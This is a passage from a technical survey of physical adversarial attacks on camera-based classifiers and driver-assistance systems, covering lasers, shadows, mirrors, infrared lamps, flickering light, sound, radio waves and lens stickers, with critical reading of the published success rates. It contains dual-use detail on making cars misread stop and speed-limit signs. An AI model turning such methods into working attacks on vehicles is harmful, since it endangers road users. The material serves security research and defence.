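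They also added the same beam to 1,000 photographs, without searching for the best settings for each one. The network mislabelled 58.9 per cent with a yellow beam, whose position and width they had chosen because those settings worked well, and 30.8 per cent with a one-pixel-wide beam in a different position and colour. They describe the photographs only as randomly collected, and ResNet-50 mislabels about 22 per cent of ImageNet photographs without a beam. If they didn't remove photographs that the network already mislabelled, the thin beam may have caused errors in only about 9 per cent of the photographs.

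The errors fall roughly into two groups. In some, the beam's colour combines with the object's texture to resemble something else, so the network labels a king snake under yellow light "corn". In others, the network seems to respond to the beam itself. Green beams increased the share of photographs labelled "tennis ball" from 0.10 to 2.46 per cent, and yellow and orange beams made "candle" appear much more often among the network's top five labels.

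The indoor test used three small laser pointers and three objects (a banana, a conch shell and a stop sign) against a black background. Duan and colleagues photographed each object, ran the search on the photograph and then aimed a pointer to reproduce the result. Nobody can aim a pointer exactly, so they also ran the search on shifted and rotated copies of a photograph to find a range of angles that would work. The attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time, but the test was very easy because it used only three objects and a plain background.

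Outdoors, they report a 77.43 per cent success rate against a stop sign. A rate that rounds to this figure requires at least 226 trials, so these were probably frames or photographs of one scene rather than separate attacks. They present the laser mainly as a threat in poor light, a condition in which researchers had rarely tested attacks, and acknowledge that it is still limited in a changing environment.

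Later attacks used the same approach with different shapes of light, such as spots in *Adversarial Laser Spot* (2022) and beams in *Adversarial Neon Beam* (2022).

### Shadows

A shadow removes light, whereas a projector can only add it. Zhong and colleagues simulated a shadow by converting a photograph to the LAB colour space and multiplying the lightness $L$ of every pixel inside a triangle by a factor $k$, leaving the two colour channels unchanged. In 400 photographs of real shadows, lightness inside the shadow averaged 43 per cent of its value outside, while the colour channels averaged 99 and 90 per cent.

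Lightness is scaled to human perception rather than to the amount of light, so multiplying it by 0.43 cuts the light by more than 57 per cent. If the lightness of a white area falls from 80 out of 100 to about 34, the area sends the camera only about a seventh as much light as before.

The attacker chooses six numbers, two coordinates for each corner of the triangle. Zhong and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, which moves many candidate triangles at once. Each moves partly towards the best position it has found so far and partly towards the best that any candidate has found. The search stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label.

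For physical tests, the search had two added steps. It averaged the score over the original picture and ten randomly altered versions, which varied the darkness of the shadow among other things. Once it had found a wrong label, it ran again to make that label as probable as possible. This makes a majority vote over many frames less likely to correct the error.

The digital tests targeted the same types of American and German sign classifier that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked with stickers. With $k$ at 0.43, shadows succeeded on 98.2 per cent of the American signs and 90.5 per cent of the German ones, after about 90 and 130 queries. Weaker shadows, with $k$ at 0.70, succeeded on 72.7 and 66.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues left out photographs in which the sign was already dark, where a shadow would probably have had less effect. Using shapes with nine sides instead of three raised the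 rates to over 97 per cent for both classifiers, but such a shadow would look odd and be harder to cast.

In a dark stairwell, the researchers used a torch to cast shadows on four American speed-limit signs and filmed each sign while walking towards it. The classifier mislabelled all 100 frames of three signs and 95 frames of the fourth. The most common wrong label accounted for 71 to 93 per cent of frames, depending on the sign.

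In sunlight, the researchers used cardboard to shade part of a "speed limit 25" sign and filmed 220 frames while approaching it. The classifier mislabelled every frame, 211 of them as "speed limit 35". This error is remarkably stable for an attack that cannot target a specific label, and a majority vote across frames would not have corrected it. However, the test used only one video of one sign, and a person drew the box around the sign in every frame.

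Zhong and colleagues used the sun's movement to design a "scheduled attack", in which a fixed piece of cardboard casts the harmful shadow only at a chosen time of day. They simulated eight German speed-limit signs facing south, with the cardboard a metre away and the attack set for 8:30 in the morning. The classifier labelled a "30" sign as "80" from 8:28:07 to 8:30:06, then as "20" until 8:30:52, and was correct before and after. Across the eight signs, the attack lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. An attacker might like being able to choose the time, but the cardboard would be useless for most of the day, and a cloud could block the shadow during those few minutes.

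A shadow attack needs one strong light source, because a second lamp would light up the shadow. Bright sun helps this attack but washes out a projected image.

### Mirrors

*RFLA* (2023) uses a mirror to reflect the sun or another bright source onto the object in a simple geometric shape. The reflected light can be far stronger than a projector's. A surface facing the sun receives a median of about 47,700 lux, so a mirror that reflects 90 per cent of this onto a sign adds roughly 43,000 lux. The lit shape becomes 1.9 times as bright as the rest of the sign if the sign faces the sun, and 5 times as bright if the sign has its back to the sun and receives 10,700 lux. The 3,600-lumen projector, with its light spread over a square metre, would give ratios of 1.08 and 1.34.

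The sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so the edges of a reflected shape blur by roughly a centimetre for every metre between the mirror and the sign. This blur would destroy a detailed pattern but hardly affects a triangle that covers a third of a sign.

In digital tests, *RFLA* attacked six image classifiers with five shapes. The table gives the success rates against the first classifier and the average when the same pictures were tested on the other five.

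| Shape | Attacked network | Average of the five others |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 76.9% | 17.2% |
| Triangle | 98.1% | 34.7% |
| Rectangle | 99.3% | 45.2% |
| Pentagon | 99.6% | 44.3% |
| Hexagon | 99.5% | 47.1% |

A four-sided shape is enough to fool a network that the attacker can query. Attacks are much less successful against networks they weren't designed for, and their success depends on which network the attacker designed them for. One of the six networks was the easiest to fool with pictures designed for the others, which succeeded about 60 per cent of the time for most shapes. But rectangles and pentagons designed for that network fooled the others only about 25 per cent of the time, so designing for an easily fooled network is apparently a poor way to fool harder ones.

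### Why cameras record infrared light

Image sensors are made of silicon, which releases an electron when it absorbs a photon with enough energy. Light has enough energy at wavelengths up to about 1,100 nanometres, well past the limit of human vision. Kühr and colleagues note that many colour sensors have a small peak in sensitivity between 800 and 900 nanometres.

Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, whose dye blocks other visible colours but lets much of the infrared through. Without a separate infrared filter, infrared light therefore raises all three colour readings by different amounts and appears in the picture as red, purple or magenta, depending on the sensor. The attacker can choose the brightness and shape of the light but has almost no control over its colour in the picture.

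The earliest infrared attacks were on face recognition. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues put LEDs on a cap to light the wearer's face. On the road, according to Zimmer and colleagues, *I Can See the Light* used infrared LEDs to imitate traffic signals, and *Invisible Reflections* (2024) aimed large infrared laser spots at traffic signs. Kühr and colleagues rate the laser attack as transferable between networks and the LED attack as not. They also point out that the laser attack needed a high-power laser, which could injure people's eyes. An infrared laser spot, like a visible laser beam, has few features to adjust, so the attacker couldn't choose which wrong label the classifier gave.

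### Infrared patterns aimed at a chosen label

Zimmer and colleagues wanted that choice. They put a transparent film printed with dark squares in front of an infrared lamp and aimed it at a sign. The squares block the infrared, so the parts of the sign behind them keep their usual colour in the camera image, while the rest shifts towards red. They modelled the shift as

$$\mathrm{IR}_c=\mathrm{VIS}_c+\rho_c\,\mathrm{VIS}_r$$

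$\mathrm{VIS}_c$ is the camera's reading for colour $c$ without the lamp, $\mathrm{VIS}_r$ is the red reading, and $\rho_c$ is a measured factor that shrinks as ambient light increases. With invented factors of 0.8 for red, 0.3 for green and 0.4 for blue, a white area that reads 100 in all three colours would change to 180, 130 and 140, a strong pink. A dark numeral that reads 20 in all three would change to only 36, 26 and 28.

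This assumes that a surface reflects infrared about as well as it reflects red light, which isn't true of every paint. To check the model, the researchers photographed real signs with and without the lamp. Their attack succeeded on all the real infrared photographs and on 88 to 94 per cent of the simulated ones, so the model seems to underestimate the attack's success.

A 32-by-32-pixel image has 256 positions for squares two pixels wide, and each position can be covered or open. This grid is still coarse, but it allows far more patterns than a beam described by five numbers. The search begins with up to 192 squares in random positions. At each step it replaces some of them and keeps the new set if it brings the classifier closer to the attacker's label. It replaces 96 squares at first, about 10 halfway through and one at the end. In untargeted digital tests, the search succeeded about twice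 as often as random placement.

For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues made ten patterns for each goal. The lamp stood two metres from the sign, which received about 1,000 lux of ambient light both in a basement and in an outdoor car park. In the table, each digital trial is an image, each still physical trial is a pattern, and each moving trial is a video frame. The digital column covers German signs at 10 lux.

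| Goal | Digital | Indoors | Outdoors, still | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limit | 96.1% | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Higher speed limit | 99.9% | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 76.4% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 95.1% | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

These are strong results for a targeted attack, but they are too few to show which goal is hardest. Making the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign was the least successful attack in simulation but worked every time outdoors, while the most successful attack in simulation failed outdoors for two of ten patterns. In the moving tests at 10 kilometres an hour, the attack that aimed for any wrong label scored lower than every targeted attack, which only makes sense if the patterns and signs mattered more than the goal.

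The attack also worked at distances of 4 to 9 metres, with average success above 90 per cent in almost all camera positions, and 9 of 10 patterns for a lower speed limit worked on a second camera. The light level of 1,000 lux is well above the roughly 400 lux at which Lovisotto and colleagues' visible projector stopped being practical. But it is roughly the light of a cloudy day, and a sign facing away from the sun on a clear day gets about ten times as much. In simulations on German signs, attempts to make the classifier read a lower speed limit still succeeded 92 per cent of the time at 2,000 lux, but less than half the time at 5,000.

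Zimmer and colleagues argue that an attacker needn't query the car's own classifier, because patterns designed for one classifier also fool others. Their transfer tests support this only in part. Patterns designed for a small sign classifier fooled three larger ones 58 to 75 per cent of the time, but these were digital, untargeted attacks in near darkness. The tests don't show that an attacker could make an unknown classifier label a stop sign as "speed limit 50".

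These attacks also assume that the car relies on its cameras. In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on driving sensors, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) combined an infrared laser with false signals to the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The camera and lidar then both appeared to detect the same nonexistent objects. They tested this only in simulation, and they identify the shortage of real-world tests as a gap in the whole field.

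### A rotating infrared display

Kühr and colleagues wanted an infrared pattern that the attacker could change or switch on from a distance. In their display, a small motor drives two blades fitted with infrared LEDs. If the camera's exposure is long enough, the moving lights merge into a bright disc or two bright sectors.

Another black-box search found the best position for the display. A program pasted photographs of the real display onto a picture of the sign at every point of a grid. At each point, it randomly varied the shape, rotation, size, brightness and viewing angle, then counted how many of the resulting pictures a network mislabelled. The counts formed a map of the most vulnerable areas. The search needs only the network's labels, and a new sign requires only one new photograph.

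The physical tests used a camera without an infrared filter, 5 to 20 metres from the sign. The researchers placed a 30-centimetre display according to the maps for two networks, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt small, both trained on German signs. The table gives the share of frames with a wrong label in 30-second indoor videos.

| Sign | Network | Shape | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
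| Stop | ResNet-50 | Disc | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop | ResNet-50 | Two sectors | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop | ConvNeXt small | Disc | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop | ConvNeXt small | Two sectors | 91.3% | 77.8% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| 30 km/h | ResNet-50 | Disc | 3.3% | 76.7% | 100% | 56.0% |
| 30 km/h | ResNet-50 | Two sectors | 16.7% | 79.1% | 96.3% | 88.0% |
| 30 km/h | ConvNeXt small | Disc | 4.1% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |
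| 30 km/h | ConvNeXt small | Two sectors | 2.1% | 99.5% | 41.1% | 84.4% |

Neither the camera nor the sign moved during a video, so each percentage is based on little more than one trial. With the blades spinning and the LEDs off, both networks labelled the signs correctly at every distance. This is a good control because it shows that the light caused the errors, not the object in front of the sign.

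The most common wrong label was "no vehicles", a sign that in Germany is a white disc with a red border. On camera, a bright disc on a red stop sign looks rather like that. As with the laser beams, the light pushes the classifier towards labels for things that resemble it.

The display failed almost completely on the speed-limit sign at 5 metres, where between 2 and 17 per cent of frames had a wrong label. Stickers, by contrast, usually lose their effect at a distance. A car approaching the sign with the display would misread it from far away and read it correctly only at the last moment. At 30 kilometres an hour, the car covers the final 5 metres in 0.6 seconds, so the correct reading would come too late to be much use.

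A 20-centimetre display on the same sign did better than the larger one at 5 metres, succeeding in 20 to 100 per cent of frames, so size doesn't explain the failure at close range. Position does matter, at least at close range. When the researchers deliberately put the display in a poor place on the stop sign, it succeeded in at most 5.3 per cent of frames at 5 and 10 metres, but at 20 metres it still fooled ResNet-50 in every frame when it showed a disc.

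Kühr and colleagues ran the same stop-sign videos through ten networks that had not been used to choose the position. They tested two shapes on each network, giving 20 combinations at every distance. At 5 metres, the attack's success rate was zero for 16 of the 20 combinations. At 20 metres, it was 100 per cent for 17 of them, though one of these networks also made mistakes at that distance with the LEDs off. ConvNeXt base, a larger relative of one of the networks used in the search, was the most resistant sign classifier, with a success rate of at most 22.5 per cent. These results support the claim that the attack transfers to other networks when the sign is distant, but mostly contradict it at close range.

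In an indoor car park, a car drove five times towards a speed-limit sign fitted with a 15-centimetre display, starting 30 metres away and travelling at up to 10 kilometres an hour. Most of the seven networks mislabelled the majority of frames in every run. But ResNet-50's error rate ranged from 28 to 64 per cent between runs, even with the same car, sign and display. Many attacks in this literature were tested in a single drive, and this spread suggests how misleading the result of one drive can be.

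**Daylight.** The display cannot work in bright daylight because of a simple timing condition. To record the whole pattern, the camera has to collect light for at least one full rotation:

$$t_{\text{exp}}\ge\frac{1}{f_{\text{rot}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{exp}}$ is the exposure time and $f_{\text{rot}}$ is the number of rotations per second. At 50 rotations per second, one turn takes 20 milliseconds. A camera using a 1-millisecond exposure in sunlight would record only a twentieth of a turn. To complete a full turn in that time, the display would have to spin 1,000 times a second. The tips of a 30-centimetre display would then move at over 900 metres a second, nearly three times the speed of sound.

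The researchers therefore tested the attack at night, with car headlights on the sign. The speed-limit results at 5 metres improved to between 27 and 100 per cent, because the camera adjusts to the dark and the LEDs look brighter. But the two-sector shape on the stop sign fooled ConvNeXt small in only 0.2 per cent of frames at 15 metres. Kühr and colleagues attribute this to the timing condition, an explanation that is a little surprising because cameras generally use longer exposures at night.

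In the car park, magnets held the 15-centimetre display to the sign, so an attacker would have to reach the sign first, as with a sticker. The 30-centimetre display, which produced the strongest results, stood on a tripod in front of the sign without touching it. But this equipment would be visible and would have to stay in exactly the right place.

Kühr and colleagues also built a display with coloured LEDs, which removes the need for an unfiltered camera. On a stop sign, blue, cyan and magenta discs succeeded in every frame at every distance, while red, green and yellow discs never succeeded at 5 metres. Blue, cyan and magenta all contain blue light, and a red sign normally reflects very little of it. But people can see this display when it is on, so it loses infrared's main advantage of being invisible.

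## Experiments that disturb the camera rather than the object

An attacker can also exploit the way a camera takes a picture. Researchers have mostly done this with light that flickers too fast for people to notice, but they have also used sound, radio waves, and stickers or tape on the lens. Some of these methods can make the classifier output a wrong label that the attacker chose, while others only spoil the picture.

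### How a flickering lamp becomes stripes

A rolling-shutter camera starts exposing each row of the image slightly later than the row above. Suppose the delay is 30 microseconds and a lamp flickers at 1,000 hertz, so that it is on for 500 microseconds and then off for 500. The camera starts about 17 rows in each of these periods, so if the exposure is very short, the picture has alternating bright and dark stripes about 17 rows tall. A frame of 1,080 rows fits about 32 pairs of stripes.

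A longer exposure blurs the stripes because each row collects light from more of the flicker cycle. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, describe this with an average:

$$g(y)=\frac{1}{t_{\text{exp}}}\int_{0}^{t_{\text{exp}}}f(s_y+u)\,du$$

Here $s_y$ is the moment when row $y$ starts, $u$ is the time since then, $t_{\text{exp}}$ is the exposure time and $f$ is the lamp's brightness at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a lamp that is either on or off, $g(y)$ is simply the share of the row's exposure during which the lamp was on. In the 1,000-hertz example, it takes these values:

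| Exposure (microseconds) | Darkest row | Brightest row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 100% |
| 500 | 0% | 100% |
| 750 | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 33% | 67% |
| 4,250 | 47% | 53% |

With an exposure of 1,000 microseconds, every row collects light for exactly one full cycle. All rows therefore receive the same amount of light, wherever in the cycle they start, and the stripes vanish. The stripes return when the exposure falls between whole numbers of cycles, but they are fainter at longer exposures.

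Ambient light also weakens the stripes. The recorded brightness of a pixel is

$$I=I_{\text{amb}}+I_{\text{sig}}\cdot g(y)$$

where $I_{\text{amb}}$ is the reading under ambient light alone and $I_{\text{sig}}$ is what the lamp adds at full power. If the two are equal, the bright stripes are at most twice as bright as the dark ones. At an exposure of 750 microseconds, they are only 1.25 times as bright.

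Stripes also occur without an attacker, because ordinary mains-powered lamps flicker too. In *BurstDeflicker*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 4,000 real photographs with this fault to help train programs that remove it. Someone who noticed faint stripes in a picture might reasonably blame the lighting.

### Choosing a label with coloured stripes

Sayles and colleagues lit objects with a pair of coloured LEDs and varied the red, green and blue light separately, so each stripe in the image could have its own colour. They divided the light signal into intervals, each lasting as long as one row of the shrunken image that the classifier receives. With about 250 rows and three colours, the attacker has roughly 770 numbers to choose, compared with five for a laser beam. But every stripe runs across the full width of the image, so the attacker can't change one side of an object without changing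 the other.

The lamp and the camera are not synchronised, so the pattern can start at any row. The researchers therefore averaged over random starting rows as well as viewpoints and colour errors. They left the size of the perturbation unlimited because people could not see the stripes.

The researchers found that they couldn't pick target labels at random. They briefly ran an untargeted attack on each object and chose the ten most probable wrong labels as targets, leaving out close relatives such as "cup" for a coffee mug. In simulation, the three best labels for each of five objects gave success rates from 35 per cent (a rifle labelled "binoculars") to 99 per cent (a mug labelled "perfume"). Because these were the most favourable labels, the figures are weak evidence of how well the attack would work for someone who needs a particular label, such as a speed limit.

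In the physical test, Sayles and colleagues photographed a mug with a phone from various angles and distances. At an exposure of 1/2,000 of a second, the classifier labelled the mug "perfume" in 84 per cent of 167 images. At 1/750 of a second, it did so in 72 per cent of 194 images. Without the attack signal, the classifier labelled every image correctly.

The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second (4,000 microseconds). Each interval of the light signal lasted 120 microseconds, so a row exposed for 4,000 microseconds blends 33 intervals into one colour, compared with about four at 1/2,000 of a second.

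The need for a short exposure is a serious limit indoors. Because the LEDs compete with ambient light, Sayles and colleagues expect attackers to work in dim or controlled lighting. But in dim light, cameras on automatic settings lengthen their exposures, often well beyond 1/250 of a second. Sayles and colleagues chose the phone's exposure themselves, whereas an attacker would have to make the LEDs bright enough for the camera to shorten its exposure, or find a camera that already uses a short one.

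They suggest preparing separate signals for different exposures and light levels, then switching to whichever suits the conditions. An attacker could do this with a compromised smart bulb near a video doorbell, for example. The attacker could also change the target label or stop the attack immediately, neither of which is possible with a sticker. To choose the right signal, however, the attacker has to know the camera's exposure at the time.

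### Stripes on a moving car's camera

As a car approaches a sign, a sticker on it grows in the image in proportion to the sign, but the stripes stay the same height because that height depends on the camera's timing. In the 1,000-hertz example, one bright and one dark stripe together take up about 33 rows at any distance. A distant sign that is 20 rows tall would contain less than one pair, while the same sign at 100 rows would contain three. The pattern on the sign therefore keeps changing as the car approaches. In simulation, Sayles and colleagues' attack kept working until the object filled only about 10 per cent of the image, and a road sign usually fills much less than that.

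*GhostStripe* (2024) used flickering LEDs to light a traffic sign and create stripes in a car's camera image. To keep the stripes stable, so that the car would read the same wrong label in frame after frame, the attack tracked the car and adjusted the flicker as the sign grew in the camera's view. A more precise version also used a sensor attached near the camera's wiring to detect when each frame began. That version doesn't require touching the sign, but the attacker needs access to the car.

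Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, aimed a pulsed laser directly at the camera. Far more of the light reaches the sensor this way than if it bounced off an object first. They produced stripes on all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, from cheap home cameras to an iPhone, but not on a camera with a global shutter, which exposes all its rows at once.

The number of rows that one pulse affects is at most

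$$N_{\max}=\left\lceil\frac{t_{\text{exp}}}{\Delta t}\right\rceil+\left\lceil\frac{t_{\text{on}}}{\Delta t}\right\rceil$$

where $t_{\text{exp}}$ is the exposure time, $t_{\text{on}}$ is the length of the pulse and $\Delta t$ is the delay between rows. The brackets mean rounding up. On one surveillance camera, $\Delta t$ was 18.5 microseconds. Outdoors, that camera chose an exposure of about 32 microseconds in sunshine and 200 under cloud. A pulse of 533 microseconds would therefore affect up to 31 rows on a sunny day and 40 on a cloudy one.

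Cameras use short exposures in daylight, which keep this attack's stripes sharp but reduce the laser light each row collects. In the team's tests, the attack made detectors miss fewer objects at the shorter exposures.

To measure that effect, they recorded stripes in a dark enclosure and added them digitally to frames from 75 driving and surveillance videos, producing about 7 million altered frames. At the strongest setting, the SSD detector missed up to 90 per cent of the objects it had found in the clean frames, and Faster R-CNN missed up to 65 per cent. By their formula, stripes at that setting were 40 rows tall and recurred every 72 rows, so laser light covered more than half of the picture and the missed detections aren't very surprising. Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few broad ones with the same total amount of light, probably because narrow stripes disrupt the fine edges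 that detectors rely on.

The physical tests showed that the stripes appear on real cameras, but the detection rates all come from digital overlays. Köhler and colleagues also assumed that the attacker never sees the camera's picture, so the stripes land in random places and the attacker can't single out one pedestrian or sign. They presented it as a less obvious alternative to blinding a camera. In one setting, a monitor that looked for sudden changes between frames caught every blinding attack but only 6.55 per cent of the striped frames. This test measured only what software would notice, so a bystander might still see the laser.

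*Rolling Colors* (2022) used a laser to put a coloured stripe over the image of a traffic light. According to *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), which tests printed patches against traffic-light detectors, this kind of attack was better at turning green into red than red into green, so a needless stop would be easier to cause than a missed red light. The attacker also has to track the car and synchronise the laser with its camera. If the traffic light takes up 20 rows of the image and each row starts 30 microseconds after the last, the camera passes over the light in 0.6 milliseconds of a frame that lasts about 33 milliseconds. The laser pulse has to arrive in that interval in every frame, even as the car's motion shifts the traffic light to different rows.

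*Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes an attack that aims a projector at the camera to exploit lens flare, in which light reflects inside the lens and forms a faint extra image. By also exploiting the camera's automatic exposure, an attacker can add a nonexistent object to the image or alter a real one. Because lens flare can carry a pattern with its own shape and colours, the attacker has much more control over the result than with a flickering light.

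### Pulsed light and merged exposures

FLASH, a pulsed-light attack by Domeke and colleagues, targets cameras that merge several exposures into one high-dynamic-range picture. Merging works properly only if the light stays about the same across the exposures.

One cited type of sensor uses exposures of roughly 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. Suppose a lamp emits a one-millisecond pulse every 10 milliseconds. The longest exposure always collects five pulses' worth of light. The shortest overlaps a pulse only about 18 per cent of the time, so it usually records the scene as if the lamp were off. The exposures then give conflicting measurements of the scene's brightness. A steady lamp would not cause this conflict, because it would add light to each exposure in proportion to its length.

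Cameras handle the conflict differently, and manufacturers don't publish how their software merges exposures. A picture may come out dark because the software discards the long exposure as too bright and relies on the short one, which is almost black at night. The attacker doesn't need to know these details, but the attack only degrades the image, and any wrong label that follows is due to chance.

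The team tested seven cameras indoors and an eighth in a parked car. Indoors, they compared FLASH against three other conditions: no lamp, a steady lamp of matched brightness, and flashes at random frequencies. The table gives the share of frames with extreme darkening, which the team defined as a drop in brightness of at least 80 per cent from the comparison recording.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
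|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (not merging exposures) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Kodak PixPro, onn Indoor Camera, Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Comparing with random flashes is the better test of whether timing matters, and it halves the iPhone's figure. The iPhone's picture was also unstable rather than constantly dark. Half the frames had collapsed under FLASH, but the median frame was still brighter than under steady light.

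The Wyze figures are consistent but easy to misread, because darkening is measured against the picture under steady lamplight. In one comparison, the median brightness was 11.2 with the lamp off, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under FLASH. An 80 per cent drop from 68.2 leaves 13.6, so a frame could count as extremely darkened and still be brighter than the room was with the lamp off. The attack mostly left a dark room looking dark, although it is odd for a lamp shining at a camera not to brighten the picture. The FLASH median is below 13.6, which implies that more than half of the frames were extremely darkened, so these medians probably come from a different recording than the 33.7 per cent.

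The same doubt applies to the camera's low-visibility response, switching on its spotlight or infrared lamp. FLASH triggered this response every time, but Domeke and colleagues don't report how often it occurred in the unlit room, where the camera might have responded the same way.

The Raspberry Pi HQ camera was the control for merging, because it used only one exposure per picture. It rarely showed extreme darkening, but between 27 and 30 per cent of its frames lost at least half their brightness. Pulsed light can evidently disturb single-exposure cameras too. Because the study included only one such camera, it is hard to say how much of the effect on the others comes from merging.

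The effect depends on darkness and weakens with distance. On the iPhone, the pulses changed the median brightness by 60.4 units in an unlit room, but by only 6.1 units at 27 lux and 4.5 at 239 lux. Street lighting at a major junction can reach 27 lux, so it alone might suppress much of the effect. The change also fell from 60.6 units at 2 metres to 12.6 at 8 metres. In simulated daylight, the attack changed the picture's brightness by less than about 8 per cent even at the closest settings.

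The eighth camera was a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The team parked the car and put the lamp three metres in front of the camera. OpenPilot displayed a green path when the road was clear and a red, blocked path when a person or object was ahead, but it displayed neither under FLASH.

In the recorded video, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 of 100 frames, and in the worst frame its contrast with the background fell by 90.8 per cent. But the areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter in every frame, with glare and a dark band elsewhere in the picture. The researchers observed only the video and the display, so they couldn't tell whether OpenPilot had failed to detect the objects. Because the car was parked, they also couldn't tell whether the missing path would lead to a crash or to a warning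 for the driver to take over.

A car with radar or lidar might also detect the obstacle without the camera. There is little evidence on this point, because most of the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed attack one type of sensor in isolation.

### Sound and radio waves

Many cameras use image stabilisation, which measures the camera's movement with a tiny motion sensor and shifts the lens or the image to compensate. The sensor contains a small vibrating structure that sound at the right frequency can shake. The sensor then registers movement that isn't happening, and the stabiliser blurs a sharp picture by correcting for it. *Poltergeist* (2021) used this effect against object detectors, with patterns of blur that hid objects, created false ones or changed their labels.

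Longer exposures produce more blur. Suppose sound makes the sensor report a rotation of 10 degrees a second, and the camera spreads 60 degrees of the scene across 1,920 pixels. The stabiliser then moves the image by 0.1 degrees, or about three pixels, during a 10-millisecond exposure, but by only about a third of a pixel during a one-millisecond exposure. An acoustic attack therefore works best with the long exposures that defeat rolling-shutter stripes.

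The attack requires the target camera to have stabilisation and the sound to be tuned to its particular motion sensor. Sound intensity also falls to a quarter each time the distance doubles, so a roadside speaker would have to be very loud to affect a passing car. Engine vibration or a camera housing could also interfere. A device fixed to the car would be more reliable, but the attacker would have to get to the car to attach it.

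Radio waves can disturb a camera's electronics directly. Each pixel's reading travels through circuits as a small electrical signal, and these circuits can pick up radio waves like an antenna. In 2022, Köhler's group used radio waves to change the brightness values that a CCD sensor produces. CCD sensors usually have a global shutter, which protects them from rolling-shutter attacks but not from this one. *GlitchHiker* (2023) disrupted the connection between the sensor and the camera's processor, causing glitches such as coloured bands in the picture.

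Electromagnetic attacks don't need a view of the lens, so they could in principle work on a camera facing away from the attacker. But the attacker needs a signal generator, an amplifier and an antenna within a few tens of centimetres of the camera. They must also find a frequency that the camera's circuits pick up, which differs between camera models. Metal shielding would weaken the signal. These limits make the method more plausible against a fixed camera that someone can approach than against one on a moving car.

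### Stickers, scratches and tape on the lens

Köhler and colleagues point out that an attacker who can reach the camera can simply break it or paint over it. A subtler change to the lens could last longer, because the camera still produces a normal-looking picture.

A camera focuses on distant objects, so a dot on a lens sticker is badly out of focus and appears as a large, soft blob. Even a completely opaque dot one millimetre wide would cover only a sixteenth of a lens opening four millimetres wide, darkening the affected part of the picture by about 6 per cent. The attacker therefore can't draw sharp edges or lettering and has to rely on the position and tint of a few blobs.

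Li, Schmidt and Kolter showed in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) that altering the camera can be enough to fool a classifier. They printed a sticker with translucent coloured dots, optimised so that the classifier would give one kind of object a chosen wrong label. A sticker on a road sign affects only that sign, but a sticker on the lens affects every object of the targeted kind in the camera's view, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance where the camera will go.

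*The Translucent Patch* (2021) applied the idea to object detectors. The patch was meant to hide stop signs while leaving other objects detectable, since a camera that missed everything would quickly arouse suspicion. This is harder than hiding everything, because the same blobs cover all the objects in that part of the picture.

He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, used a small scratch on the lens or its cover instead of a printed pattern. When bright light hits the scratch, it produces a streak that can shift a neural network's estimates of how far away things are. The scratch looks like ordinary wear and has little effect until a bright light is in view. But the attack doesn't make a classifier choose a wrong label.

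In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented the Perspective-Shift Attack, which uses tape on a car's camera or lidar. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, notes that the attacker has to touch the sensor, but that both are accessible from outside the car. He also doubts that drivers check them for tape, which seems right for a private car left on the street overnight. A company that regularly cleans and inspects its vehicles would be more likely to find the tape.

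Tape on both the camera and the lidar would be especially troublesome. Cars often use lidar to check the camera's output, and this check works only if the two sensors don't produce the same error.

### Patches that wait for a trigger

A printed patch affects every vehicle that passes it, and someone may notice the errors and remove it. *TPatch* (2023) combines a patch with the acoustic attack on image stabilisation, so that the patch has no effect until the attacker plays a sound. In simplified form, its designers looked for a pattern $\delta$ that minimises

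$$J\big(f(B(x+\delta)),\,y^*\big)+J\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where $x$ is the scene, $B$ is the blur that the sound causes, $y^*$ is the result the attacker wants and $y$ is the correct result. The first term makes the blurred patch fool the network $f$. The second makes the network respond correctly when the patch is sharp.

The blur alone is imprecise because it affects the whole picture. The patch supplies the detail that steers the network towards a particular mistake. However, the attacker has to put up the patch in advance and then direct a loud enough sound at the right car at the right moment. Natural motion blur could also set off the patch by accident or spoil the planned blur.

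*L-HAWK* (2025) uses a laser as the trigger instead. The patch fools the network only when the laser alters the camera's image. A laser reaches much further than sound, so the attacker can stand further from the road, but they need a clear line of sight to the camera and must keep the beam on it while the car moves.

Triggered patches are also hard to classify as invasive or non-invasive. A patch stuck to a stop sign is invasive even though it has no effect until triggered, while one on a nearby wall is an added object. The sound or laser that activates the patch touches neither the sign nor the camera. An inspector who photographed the sign and ran the picture through the car's own classifier would get the correct label.

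## Tests on moving cars and commercial driving systems

Besides labeling single frames, a car's software may track a sign over many frames, keep it in memory or compare camera data with radar data. Each of these steps can cancel an error or prolong it. Carmakers generally keep this software secret, so researchers who test a commercial car must rely mostly on what it displays and how it drives.

### Printed speed-limit signs

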